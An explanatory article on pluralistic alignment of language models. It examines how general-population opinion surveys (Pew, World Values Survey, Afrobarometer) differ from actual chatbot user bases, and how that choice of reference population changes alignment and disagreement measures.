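# Chatbot users and general-population value surveys: how the two populations differ, and what that does to measures of disagreement

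## Why does it matter whose opinions a chatbot is compared with?

Pluralistic alignment research tries to make AI systems reflect, or at least accommodate, people's differing values instead of one averaged preference. Most of this work concerns large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To check whether a model reflects human disagreement, researchers need a record of what people disagree about and what share of them hold each view, and they often take it from national opinion surveys. A chatbot's users overlap with a country's adults but are not the same group, so a model that mirrors one group may represent the other poorly.

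Developers usually train a chatbot by asking people to compare candidate answers, then adjusting the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, pointed out that the procedure assumes a model should fit the "average" human preference, and so treats differences between people as noise. That average also depends on who gives the feedback. According to *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), a review of such work, most articles relied on fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model, and in one project from 2022, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), choosing a model based on the preferences of American men alone tended to serve a representative American sample worse than choosing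 it based on a sample of everyone.

### Three aims

Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three things a pluralistic model might do, and later surveys of the field have kept their scheme. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model with this aim would set out the case for expanding car-free streets broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping access as it is. Steerable pluralism means adapting to a stated view. If someone tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, its answer should follow that priority coherently. Distributional pluralism means matching the proportions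 of views in a population. If, hypothetically, 50% want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers at about the same rates.

A model can succeed at one of these kinds of pluralism and fail at another. A chatbot that always lists all three positions doesn't tell its user how many people hold each. If it instead matches the proportions exactly, it may still give any single user only one position, so distributional pluralism suits some uses better than others. Sorensen and colleagues have in mind uses such as simulating a population or piloting a survey. They consider its randomness undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and they warn that a model that matches proportions will often repeat a common opinion, even a harmful one.

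### The missing population

Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, write distributional pluralism as an equation:

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x)

The *reference population* is the people whose opinions a model is compared with or tuned to. When someone asks the model a question, the probability of each answer should equal the share of the reference population that gives it. Suppose the question is whether the country should drastically reduce immigration. If 80% of the population oppose the idea and 20% support it, the model should answer "no" 80% of the time and "yes" 20% of the time.

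The 80% could be a share of a country's citizens, of all its adult residents, or of the people who put such questions to the chatbot, some of whom live elsewhere and mean a different country by "the country." The right-hand side of the equation has no value until the population G is specified. Two researchers can score the same model against different populations and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Sorensen and colleagues asked "who is the target distribution?" for a general model like ChatGPT, but left the question open.

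The other aims also depend on a population's opinions, but less closely. For Sorensen and colleagues, one way for an answer to count as reasonable is that significant swaths of the population would agree with it, so an Overton model also needs a reference population. But a view whose support rises from 20% to 35% was probably already among the reasonable answers and stays there, whereas a distributional target changes with every percentage point. In steerable pluralism, the request specifies the perspective, but checking that the model got a conservative or Catholic perspective right still takes evidence from conservatives or Catholics.

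### Weights

A population's opinion is a mixture of the opinions of its groups, and Wu and Bodhwani give the standard formula for the mixture:

P(y | x) = Σ_g w_g · P(y | x, g)

P(y | x, g) is the share of group g that gives answer y to question x, and the weight w_g is group g's share of the reference population. The overall share giving answer y is the sum of P(y | x, g) × w_g across all groups. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so giving one group more weight leaves less for the rest. A group's weight determines how much its answers affect the overall figure, and a group with a weight of zero has no effect.

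In the car-free streets example, suppose (with invented numbers) that 70% of people under 35 and 40% of older people want more of these streets. If the under-35s make up 30% of the city's adults, overall support is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 49%. If they make up 60% of a chatbot's users in the city, support among users is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 58%. Each age group holds the same opinions in both calculations, but the larger share of young people among users turns a narrow minority into a clear majority.

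That calculation assumes that young users think like young people in general, and they may not. If young people who use the chatbot support car-free streets more than those who don't, then P(y | x, g) also differs between users and the population. The part of the gap due to different weights is a *composition effect*. The part due to differences of opinion between users and non-users in the same group is *within-group selection*. Someone who knows the users' ages can use them to correct for a composition effect of age, but not for within-group selection.

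The formula requires every person to belong to exactly one group and the figures to come from a common *sampling frame*, the list or procedure from which a survey draws its respondents. A researcher who used "women" and "under-35s" as the groups would count young women twice and leave out older men. Wu and Bodhwani note that the effect of equal weights depends on how the groups are drawn, because splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed. They accept that someone who wants to protect minorities, or to do the best for the worst-served group, may have good reason to use weights other than population shares. Anyone who does this is deliberately transforming the distribution of opinion and should say so.

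Researchers already build systems that represent a population's opinions according to its make-up. In Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues published in 2024, several "community" language models each simulate part of the population, and weights such as the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the United States determine how representative each model is of the whole. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that the method assumes each model represents its community well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that starts from a country's public demographic statistics. It selects the attributes relevant to a question, constructs plausible groups from them, predicts a distribution of opinion for several perspectives within each group, and combines the predictions into a national figure.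 The statistics describe the population's make-up but not its opinions, so in principle a developer who knew the make-up of a chatbot's users could use that instead and keep the rest of the method unchanged.

A model can match the opinions of a whole population while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. In the first group 80% prefer option A, in the second 20% do, and a model swaps the two figures. Its overall estimate is still exactly right, at 50%. But if the first group makes up 80% of a chatbot's users, 68% of users prefer A and the model's estimate is 32%. The model that matched the general population exactly is off by 36 percentage points for the users.

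### Where users fit in the literature

Wu and Bodhwani separate the question of what a model should do with disagreement from the question of whose judgments define success. Earlier work often treated these as one question. For the second, Wu and Bodhwani sort human references into three classes. An *aggregate population* is any defined population that a study leaves undivided, such as a representative sample of one country. *Country and region* applies when a study makes geography an explicit condition or compares places. A *subgroup* is part of a population defined by social or demographic attributes, such as age or religion. Under this scheme, a national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets, even when both come from the same survey.

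Wu and Bodhwani's coding rules have no separate class for the users of a given model. A study that named a chatbot's users as its reference and collected their opinions could presumably be classed as using an aggregate population, but none of the work they put in that class is described this way. They collected 70 works and found 29 that stated both an aim and an empirical human reference, which gave 38 entries because some papers count more than once. Of these entries, 18 come under distributional pluralism: ten for countries and regions, five for subgroups and three for aggregate populations. Wu and Bodhwani coded each paper once, without a second independent coder, and present the counts as a description of their own collection, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the preference for countries is clear enough.

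They come closest to discussing users in an appendix on deployment, where they list "which population is relevant" among the choices that benchmarks usually hold fixed. They also ask for evaluations in which gains for frequent users do not hide a loss of visibility for everyone else.

The gap in the classification comes from the data available to researchers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as two widely used benchmarks for distributional alignment, and both use surveys of the public. OpinionQA, which *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced, compares models with American survey respondents, and GlobalOpinionQA compares them with respondents from many countries.

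### Two populations, two amounts of disagreement

A chatbot's *user base* is the people who use a given deployed model in a stated period. The usual count is by person, so someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who asks fifty a day. Counting by message would give frequent users more weight and quite possibly produce a different majority.

Chatbot users are hard to sample properly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, found no comprehensive sampling frame for them and recruited through Reddit and professional networks. Its respondents came from 37 countries, with 38% in North America and 36% in South Asia, and the researchers suspect they reached too many power users and technology professionals.

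A *general-population survey*, one designed to represent all adults or all adult citizens of a country, has a much better frame, but for a different target. The University of Michigan's *Coverage error*, a glossary entry for survey researchers, defines the term as a lack of one-to-one correspondence between the frame and the target population. If a frame that covers a country's adults well is used to represent a chatbot's users, it includes adults who never open the chatbot and misses users who are minors or live abroad. The survey is still sound for its original purpose, because this coverage error arises only when the target changes.

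The two populations may differ in how much their members disagree, as well as in their average opinion. *Polarisation* can mean either how spread out opinions are or how far they gather into opposed groups. For example, on a five-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for", the residents of one town might be spread evenly over all five points, while in another town half are at point two and half at point four. Opinion is more spread out in the first town, but more clearly gathered into two camps in the second. Anyone who claims that one population is more polarised than another therefore has to state which measure they are using.

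General-population surveys describe all adults in a country. A chatbot serves only some of those adults, along with people the surveys never reach, so its users may disagree among themselves more or less than the general population does. Suppose a city's adults are evenly split over car-free streets, but nine in ten of a chatbot's users there are in favour. A model matched to the adults would oppose car-free streets in half of its answers, though only one in ten of its users do. A model matched to the users would make the divided city look nearly unanimous. Both models would satisfy the equation for distributional pluralism, but with a different population as G.

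## What do Pew, the World Values Survey and Afrobarometer measure, and how did they come to stand in for users?

In many alignment studies, the population G is a country's adults, because good records of their opinions exist. Most of these records come from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, and the World Values Survey, an academic programme that has surveyed people around the world since 1981. Afrobarometer, a pan-African research network, runs similar surveys in more than 30 countries, many of which the World Values Survey does not cover.

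### Who the surveys reach

Pew's main American survey is the American Trends Panel, a group of adults who have agreed to answer questionnaires regularly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pew ran the panel's Wave 187. The table compares that wave with Wave 7 of the World Values Survey and with Afrobarometer's design, as described in its *Sampling principles and weighting* and *Surveys and methods*.

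| | Pew, Wave 187 | World Values Survey, Wave 7 | Afrobarometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Adults living in the US, outside institutions | Residents aged 18 and over in private households, whatever their citizenship | Citizens aged 18 and over, outside institutions |
| Sampling | Random postal addresses, then a standing panel | Random samples, with a design for each country | Random areas, then households, then one adult in each |
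| Interview mode | Online, with a few by telephone | Mainly face to face; online, post or telephone in some countries | Face to face, on tablets |
| Languages | English and Spanish | Every language that at least 15% of the country speaks | The respondent's choice |
| Sample per country | 5,119 | Usually an effective sample of at least 1,000, 1,200 or 1,500, depending on the country | 1,200 or 2,400 |
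| Fieldwork | 17–23 February 2026 | 2017–2022 | Repeated rounds since 1999 |
| Weighting | Chance of selection, then population benchmarks | Chance of selection | Chance of selection; a second weight makes all countries count equally |

Since 2018 Pew has recruited panelists by post. It draws households at random from a Postal Service address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and in each household it selects the adult whose birthday comes next. Of the 5,854 panelists Pew sampled for Wave 187, 87% responded. The cumulative response rate was only about 3% (0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87), because 12% of people responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of the respondents Pew then invited joined the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active when the wave began.

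With so few people left, the results depend heavily on weighting. Pew adjusts the sample to match benchmarks for age, education, race, religion, party, voting and several other things, including how often people use the internet. An online panel probably attracts people who are online a great deal, and weighting reduces their share to its level among all adults. If chatbot users go online more than other adults, as they presumably do, this correction makes the sample less representative of users even as it makes it more representative of adults.

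The panel's Wave 187 included 2,605 chatbot users, enough for Pew to give a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for them. A researcher could use that wave's questions to estimate the opinions of American adult users separately from those of American adults as a whole.

The World Values Survey sets common rules and lets each country's team apply them. It sets a minimum *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted respondents that would give the same precision as the weighted sample. The sampling frame varies by country. According to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zeland*, New Zealand's team drew names from the electoral roll, which lists citizens and permanent residents, and posted questionnaires to the people selected. The survey's general definition of the target population includes anyone who has lived in the country for six months,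 so a student on a temporary visa could belong to it and still have no chance of selection.

Afrobarometer excludes non-citizens by design. A Zimbabwean who has lived in Johannesburg for ten years isn't part of South Africa's sample, though he may use the same chatbot as his South African neighbours. The survey also excludes students in dormitories, who may well use chatbots more than most people. Interviewers visit people at home and use whatever language the respondent chooses, so someone who has never been online can take part as easily as anyone else. This helps the survey represent citizens, but it doesn't help it represent chatbot users.

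### Why alignment researchers chose them

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, gave three reasons for using Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey: social scientists had already done rigorous work on the questions, the respondents came from all over the world, and multiple-choice answers are easy to score. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, valued the World Values Survey mainly for its comparability. It keeps most of its questions the same from wave to wave and translates them under central supervision, so researchers can use one question to compare countries, languages and periods.

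Another reason researchers use these surveys is random sampling. If every adult has a known chance of selection, a researcher can estimate how much the sample's answers may differ from the country's. The surveys also publish microdata (each respondent's answers), so anyone can work out the opinions of women over 65 or of people without a degree. No comparable data on chatbot users is publicly available.

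None of these reasons, however, bears on whether a national population resembles the people who use a chatbot.

### From survey answers to an alignment score

Suppose a survey question has four possible answers: "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* turns the question into a test of a model in three steps.

The researcher first calculates each answer's share of the human responses by adding up the survey weights of the respondents who chose it. Suppose the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

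Next, the researcher gives the model the same question, with the answers labelled A to D. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the researcher records the probabilities of the four letters. The researcher scores refusals separately, so they rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose the model's probabilities for A to D are then 5%, 85%, 10% and 0%.

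The last step is to measure the distance between the two sets of figures. OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of "moving" that turns one distribution into the other, where moving a share by two answers costs twice as much as moving it by one. To get from the model's figures to the human ones, 35 percentage points have to move between the first and second answers, 20 between the second and third, and 10 between the third and fourth. The distance is therefore 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.65. With N answers the largest possible distance is N − 1, here 3, and the score for a single question is

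alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1) = 1 − 0.65 / 3 ≈ 0.78

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a model's overall score is the average across all questions.

Now suppose the answers from a chatbot's users would have split 10%, 70%, 15% and 5%. With the same model and question, changing only the reference population lowers the distance to 0.20 and raises the score to about 0.93.

The choice of distance also matters. Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and ignores the order of the answers. If every human answered "a great deal", a model that always output "a fair amount" would score as badly as one that always output "not at all". Under the Wasserstein distance, the first model would be much closer to the humans.

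### The first two data sets

OpinionQA, from 2023, has 1,498 questions from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* used it to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American adults and with 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models were about as far from the general public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to widen the gap and moved models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. All nine models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly.

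GlobalOpinionQA extended the approach to other countries. Durmus and colleagues took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, then tested one model from Anthropic, where they worked. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They also varied far less than people's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

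Asking the model how someone from a particular country would answer brought its answers closer to that country's on average, but sometimes they caricatured the country's views. When asked to answer as a Russian, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 73.9% of the time, compared with about 31% of actual Russian respondents. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

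The models in these studies have long since been replaced, but the limits the researchers acknowledged also apply to later work. OpinionQA covers one country in one language. Durmus and colleagues noted that the surveys were not designed to test language models, so a score may not measure quite the same thing in a model as in a person. They also conceded that one average per country hides disagreement within it, and that it was unclear how to handle that disagreement.

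### Work since 2025

More recent studies use the same surveys with different models or methods. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 and several other models on 144 questions from Wave 7. They asked each model to write out percentages for the answers instead of using its internal probabilities, which can be badly calibrated and which some companies don't reveal. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment across 66 countries and regions, at 0.86. Unlike Durmus and colleagues, they found that translation usually improved alignment, as it did in more than 82% of 240 comparisons.

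*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions from the same wave, varying how the prompt mentioned a country. GPT-5.4's responses moved closest to a country's actual answers when the prompt asked it to predict what someone there would say. They moved much less when the prompt only said that the user came from there.

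*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats the survey as the "ground truth", but objects to scoring one question at a time. A model could get the support for two policies right and miss that the supporters of one mostly oppose the other. The paper compares a model given prompts describing a demographic group to a model trained on text by members of such groups. The trained model came closer on individual questions, while the prompted one did slightly better on how answers to different questions are related. Neither reproduced the pattern found in people's answers. This matters for polarisation in the sense of opposed camps, because a camp is made up of people whose opinions go together across many questions.

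Survey answers have also become training material. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started with a data set that combines Wave 7 of the World Values Survey with the European Values Study and covers 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. They selected 100 people in each of 20 countries, matching each country's survey sample on sex, age and education. They kept the 41 groups of questions, out of 59, that were about what people ought to do, and dropped those about how the world is or what respondents do in private life.

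For each person and each group of questions, a language model then received the person's demographic profile and answers and wrote five everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma came with one reply that fitted the person's answers and one plausible reply that didn't. A second step made the replies longer and put them in the style of a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues report roughly 500,000 comparisons in total, though 2,000 people, 41 groups of questions and five dilemmas per group would give 410,000.

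When the researchers trained a model on one country's comparisons, its distance from that country's profile in a separate study of cultural values fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). This is good evidence that the synthetic comparisons contain information about countries, but weaker evidence about disagreement within them. A share estimated from 100 people has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, and matching the sample on sex, age and education doesn't guarantee that it matches on opinion. The study of cultural values also surveyed middle managers, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

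### Do these papers claim that respondents represent users?

OpinionQA's reference population is the "general US populace" and its demographic groups, GlobalOpinionQA's is the survey participants in each country, and Agarwal and colleagues call their data "nationally representative". These descriptions refer to residents of a country and don't imply that the respondents use chatbots.

The papers mention users earlier, when they explain why the work matters. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* begins with the effect of a model's opinions on user satisfaction and on society. Liu and colleagues open with people who talk to a model in their native language, and say that its answers should fit the views of groups "shaped by the language in which the user interacts". They then compare the answers with those of national samples. Agarwal and colleagues worry about models that push Western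 values on users elsewhere, and propose using data about national populations to address this. Each paper is concerned at least partly with users but relies on measurements of a country's adults, and none separately defends substituting one group for the other.

Wedgwood and colleagues come closest to questioning whether survey respondents can stand in for users. They ask whether speaking a language implies anything about a user's values, and they take no position on whether closer alignment is always better. Still, when they tell a model that its user is from Egypt, they score its answer against those of Egyptians whom the World Values Survey interviewed in Arabic, and so treat the user as a typical Egyptian adult.

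*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* presented OpinionQA as a "probe" for understanding models and warned against optimising for it indiscriminately, since matching the American public exactly may not be desirable. Later researchers nonetheless adopted it widely as a benchmark.

General-population surveys are a better substitute for data on users for some questions than for others. If a researcher wants to know whether a model's answers reflect Egyptian opinion at all, Egyptian adults are probably a much better guide to Egyptian users than American adults are, even if the match is rough. A survey of Egyptian adults is less reliable for measuring how divided Egyptian users are, because that depends on which Egyptians use the chatbot.

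### How old the answers are

The survey answers are also several years old. Wave 7 officially ran from 2017 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in 2022. The New Zealand team finished its fieldwork in September 2019, so none of its respondents could have used ChatGPT by then. Wedgwood and colleagues still described Wave 7 as the most recent wave in 2026, when they used it to test GPT-5.4 and most of the human answers were between four and nine years old.

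Wave 8 of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and is planned to run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People* reports that the South African team has finished its fieldwork and submitted its data, but the survey's download menu, in *WVS Wave 7 (2017-2022)*, has no Wave 8 data set. The European Values Study, which supplied part of PLURAL's source data, began a new round in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026* outline. Afrobarometer also works in rounds, and its 2023 report *Sierra Leoneans urge further action on sexual violence* draws on interviews from March 2020.

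Pew is much faster, and published the results of Wave 187 less than four months after the interviews. But the answers in a benchmark stay the same when Pew runs new surveys. OpinionQA includes questions from Waves 26 and 92, so a researcher who uses it today still compares models with the people who answered then.

Some opinions can change a lot in that time. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up slightly from 62% in 2024. Over the same two years, the figure rose by 20 percentage points to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Democrats are now the more sceptical party, so a model that matched the 2024 answers would get the difference between the parties backwards. Opinions about AI may be unusually volatile, and beliefs about religion or family probably change more slowly,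 so old data will be less accurate for some questions than for others.

Meanwhile, the user base is changing. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in one year, so even a sample that resembled users when it was surveyed might no longer do so by the time the data are public.

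## Who uses chatbots?

A Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026. Users tended to be younger and richer than other adults, but Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to use chatbots.

Most users of a global product such as ChatGPT live outside the United States. The companies that make these products have the best records of their users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish figures on who uses their chatbots and where. These figures cover far more people than any survey could, but they mostly count messages or conversations, and the companies often have to guess who wrote them.

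### American adults

Pew asked people whether they ever use "AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". The table gives the share of each group that does, and the ratio of that share to the 49% for all adults. A ratio of 1.35 means that the group makes up a 35% larger share of chatbot users than of adults.

| Group | Use chatbots | Ratio to all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 1.35 |
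| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 1.24 |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 0.86 |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 0.47 |
| Lower income | 41% | 0.84 |
| Middle income | 49% | 1.00 |
| Upper income | 66% | 1.35 |
| Men | 50% | 1.02 |
| Women | 47% | 0.96 |
| White | 46% | 0.94 |
| Hispanic | 49% | 1.00 |
| Black | 49% | 1.00 |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% | 1.43 |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 49% | 1.00 |
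| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 50% | 1.02 |

People under 30 were nearly three times as likely to use chatbots as people 65 and over. The difference by income was smaller but still large. Pew adjusts family income for household size and local prices. For a household of three, the lower tier ends at $51,900 a year and the upper tier starts at $155,600. Asian adults had the highest rate of any group, and the difference remained after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education.

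Pew's published tables don't break down chatbot use by education, but Pew records each panelist's education, so a researcher with the individual answers could calculate the breakdown. Graduates probably use chatbots more than other people, given the pattern for income, but the income figures don't show how much more.

Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost the same rate, so American chatbot users should be about as evenly split between the two parties as American adults are. Usage rates can't show whether chatbot users in either party differ from the party's non-users.

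Pew counts anyone who uses a chatbot as a user, however often they use it. About half of these users, or 24% of all adults, use chatbots daily, and 4% of adults use them "almost constantly". Men and women differ more in daily use than in overall use, with 27% of men and 20% of women using chatbots every day. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, men make up about 51% of all users and 57% of daily users.

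It is also debatable who counts as a user. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, presumably including some who never open a chatbot. A company that wants its search model to reflect disagreements among its users would have to count these people too.

### Different chatbots have different users

Pew also asked about individual products. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) gives the share of each age group that uses each one. Many people use more than one, so the columns add up to more than the share who use any chatbot.

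| Chatbot (company) | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |
| Gemini (Google) | 30% | 34% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 17% | 22% | 19% | 10% |
| Meta AI (Meta) | 14% | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| Grok (xAI) | 9% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 10% | 9% | 4% | 1% |

Age differences are much smaller for some chatbots than for others. People under 30 are about three times as likely as people 65 and over to use ChatGPT, but only 1.4 times as likely to use Meta AI. One likely reason is that Meta and Microsoft put their chatbots inside programs that older people already had. For Claude the ratio is ten to one, but this is based on very few older users, since Pew interviewed 1,290 people 65 and over and only 1% of them, or about 13, used Claude.

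The mix of men and women also varies by product. Equal shares of men and women use ChatGPT, but 22% of men and 13% of women use Copilot. Men are also more likely to use Gemini, Grok and Claude. A researcher who used American chatbot users as a whole to represent Copilot's users would include too many women and young people.

### ChatGPT around the world

According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. If 44% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States use it, they number about 120 million, which is probably no more than an eighth of all ChatGPT users.

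OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, over half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English. The most common of these languages were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. An active user is someone over 18 who sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, and their main language is the one they use in the largest number of their messages. A survey of English speakers would therefore miss more than half of these users. Those who write mainly in English don't all live in English-speaking countries, since many people in India or the Netherlands write to chatbots in English.

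Use has grown on every continent since July 2023. OpenAI found that relative growth was fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. High relative growth is easier to achieve from a low base, and it can add few users. A country that grows tenfold from 10,000 users gains 90,000, while one that triples from 10 million gains 20 million.

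OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages sent per head. In the first quarter of 2026, the Dominican Republic rose from 53rd to 44th, Haiti from 91st to 82nd and Japan from 43rd to 35th, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most in the second quarter. Ranks don't show how far apart countries are, so Haiti could pass nine countries and still send far fewer messages per head than Austria, in 11th place. OpenAI also divides by a country's whole population, including children, although its sample excludes messages from users who say they are under 18. Countries with many children therefore appear to use ChatGPT less than they would if OpenAI divided by the number of adults.

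OpenAI infers users' gender from their first names, counting only users whose name belongs to one gender more than 95% of the time. By this method, women reached approximate parity with men in 2025 and made up over half of classifiable users in early 2026. The balance varies widely by country. Female majorities are largest in countries such as Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, while male majorities are largest in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali.

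The method works well only if users whose names can't be classified resemble those whose names can. Suppose OpenAI can classify 60% of a country's users, and 52% of those have feminine names. Women could then make up anywhere from 31% of all users, if the other 40% are all men, to 71%, if they are all women. Both extremes are very unlikely, but 52% is such a narrow majority that the true share could easily be below half. OpenAI omits countries where it can't classify at least half of the active users.

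### Persons, accounts and messages

According to an often-quoted figure from 2025, ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages from adults who had stated their age. Their share of users may be quite different.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 out of every 100 users are under 26 and send 20 messages a week each, while the other 70 send 10 each. The younger users write 600 of the 1,300 messages, or 46%, though they are only 30% of the users. In general,

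share of messages = share of users × (the group's average messages / everyone's average messages)

In the example, the younger users' share of messages is 0.30 × (20 / 13) ≈ 0.46. If they sent fewer messages than average, a 46% share of messages would mean they made up more than 46% of users. Converting the published share of messages into a share of users therefore requires knowing how many messages each age group sends on average.

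OpenAI's current usage data series, Signals, also gives age as a share of messages. Each month OpenAI samples 100,000 messages, with every message equally likely to be selected, groups them by the sender's stated age and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. OpenAI explains that the earlier study selected conversations first and then one message from each, so people who have very long conversations count for more in Signals. The youngest group in Signals is also 18 to 24 instead of 18 to 25, another reason not to read the two as one series.

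In the first quarter of 2026, under-35s still sent the largest share of messages, but over-35s were gaining on them. By August, OpenAI reported that people over 35 accounted for "a 5% higher share of messages" than a year earlier. This could mean 5 percentage points or 5 per cent of the earlier share, so a share of 40%, for example, would have risen to either 45% or 42%. The gain was more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia, and almost three-quarters of European countries had above-average increases. In Southeast Asia, the share rose slightly in six of eight countries.

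These increases may come from older people who already use ChatGPT sending more messages, rather than from a change in the ages of its users. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If many people over 35 joined in 2025, their share of messages could keep rising in 2026 without any newcomers.

OpenAI's figures on language come closer to counting people, since they count each active user once, however many messages that user sends. But the company can only count accounts, and one person may have two or a family may share one. The figures also leave out anyone who hasn't sent a message in the past week, while Pew's question includes people who use a chatbot a few times a year.

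### Claude and the usage index

Anthropic publishes a regular study called the Economic Index, which draws on samples of conversations with Claude. To compare countries of different sizes, Anthropic introduced a usage index in 2025:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the world's working-age population

A country with 2% of the world's working-age people and 6% of Claude use has an index of 3. An index of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use equals its share of working-age people. The table of American adults above uses the same kind of ratio but counts people instead of conversations.

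In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic's index was highest in Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. It was 4.6 in Singapore and 2.9 in Canada, compared with 0.36 in Indonesia, 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. Because of its large population, India still ranked second in total use, behind the United States, which accounted for 21.6%.

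Income explains much of the difference. A country with 1% more GDP per head had an index about 0.7% higher, so a country twice as rich as another would typically have an index about 60% higher. Richer American states also tend to have a higher index, but income explains less of the variation there. Anthropic thinks the kinds of work people do explain much of the rest. Washington, D.C., where many office workers edit documents and look things up, had the highest index in the country at 3.82. Anthropic (2026) found in its January edition that by November 2025 the five states with the most use had about half of the American total but only 38% of the working-age population.

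Anthropic's evidence gives less reason than OpenAI's to think that poorer countries are catching up. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March edition that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of per-capita use, up from 45%. Both companies may be right. ChatGPT could be spreading to poorer countries while Claude remains a product for richer ones, and use can grow fast in relative terms in small markets while becoming more concentrated elsewhere.

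The clearest evidence on who uses Claude comes from a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) invited a random sample of users and linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their use of Claude. Only 12% of the respondents were women. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, fields that account for 4% of American jobs, and another 23% were managers, compared with 7% of American workers.

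By contrast, feminine names now slightly outnumber masculine ones among ChatGPT's users. Part of the difference may come from the methods. Anthropic's respondents chose whether to answer, and the company excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions over a few weeks. If women use Claude less often than men, as they do chatbots in general in the United States, this rule would remove a larger share of women than of men. Anthropic also compared respondents from many countries with one country's workforce. Still, these problems would have to be very large to reduce women's share from half to 12%, and Pew also found that men were more likely than women to use Claude.

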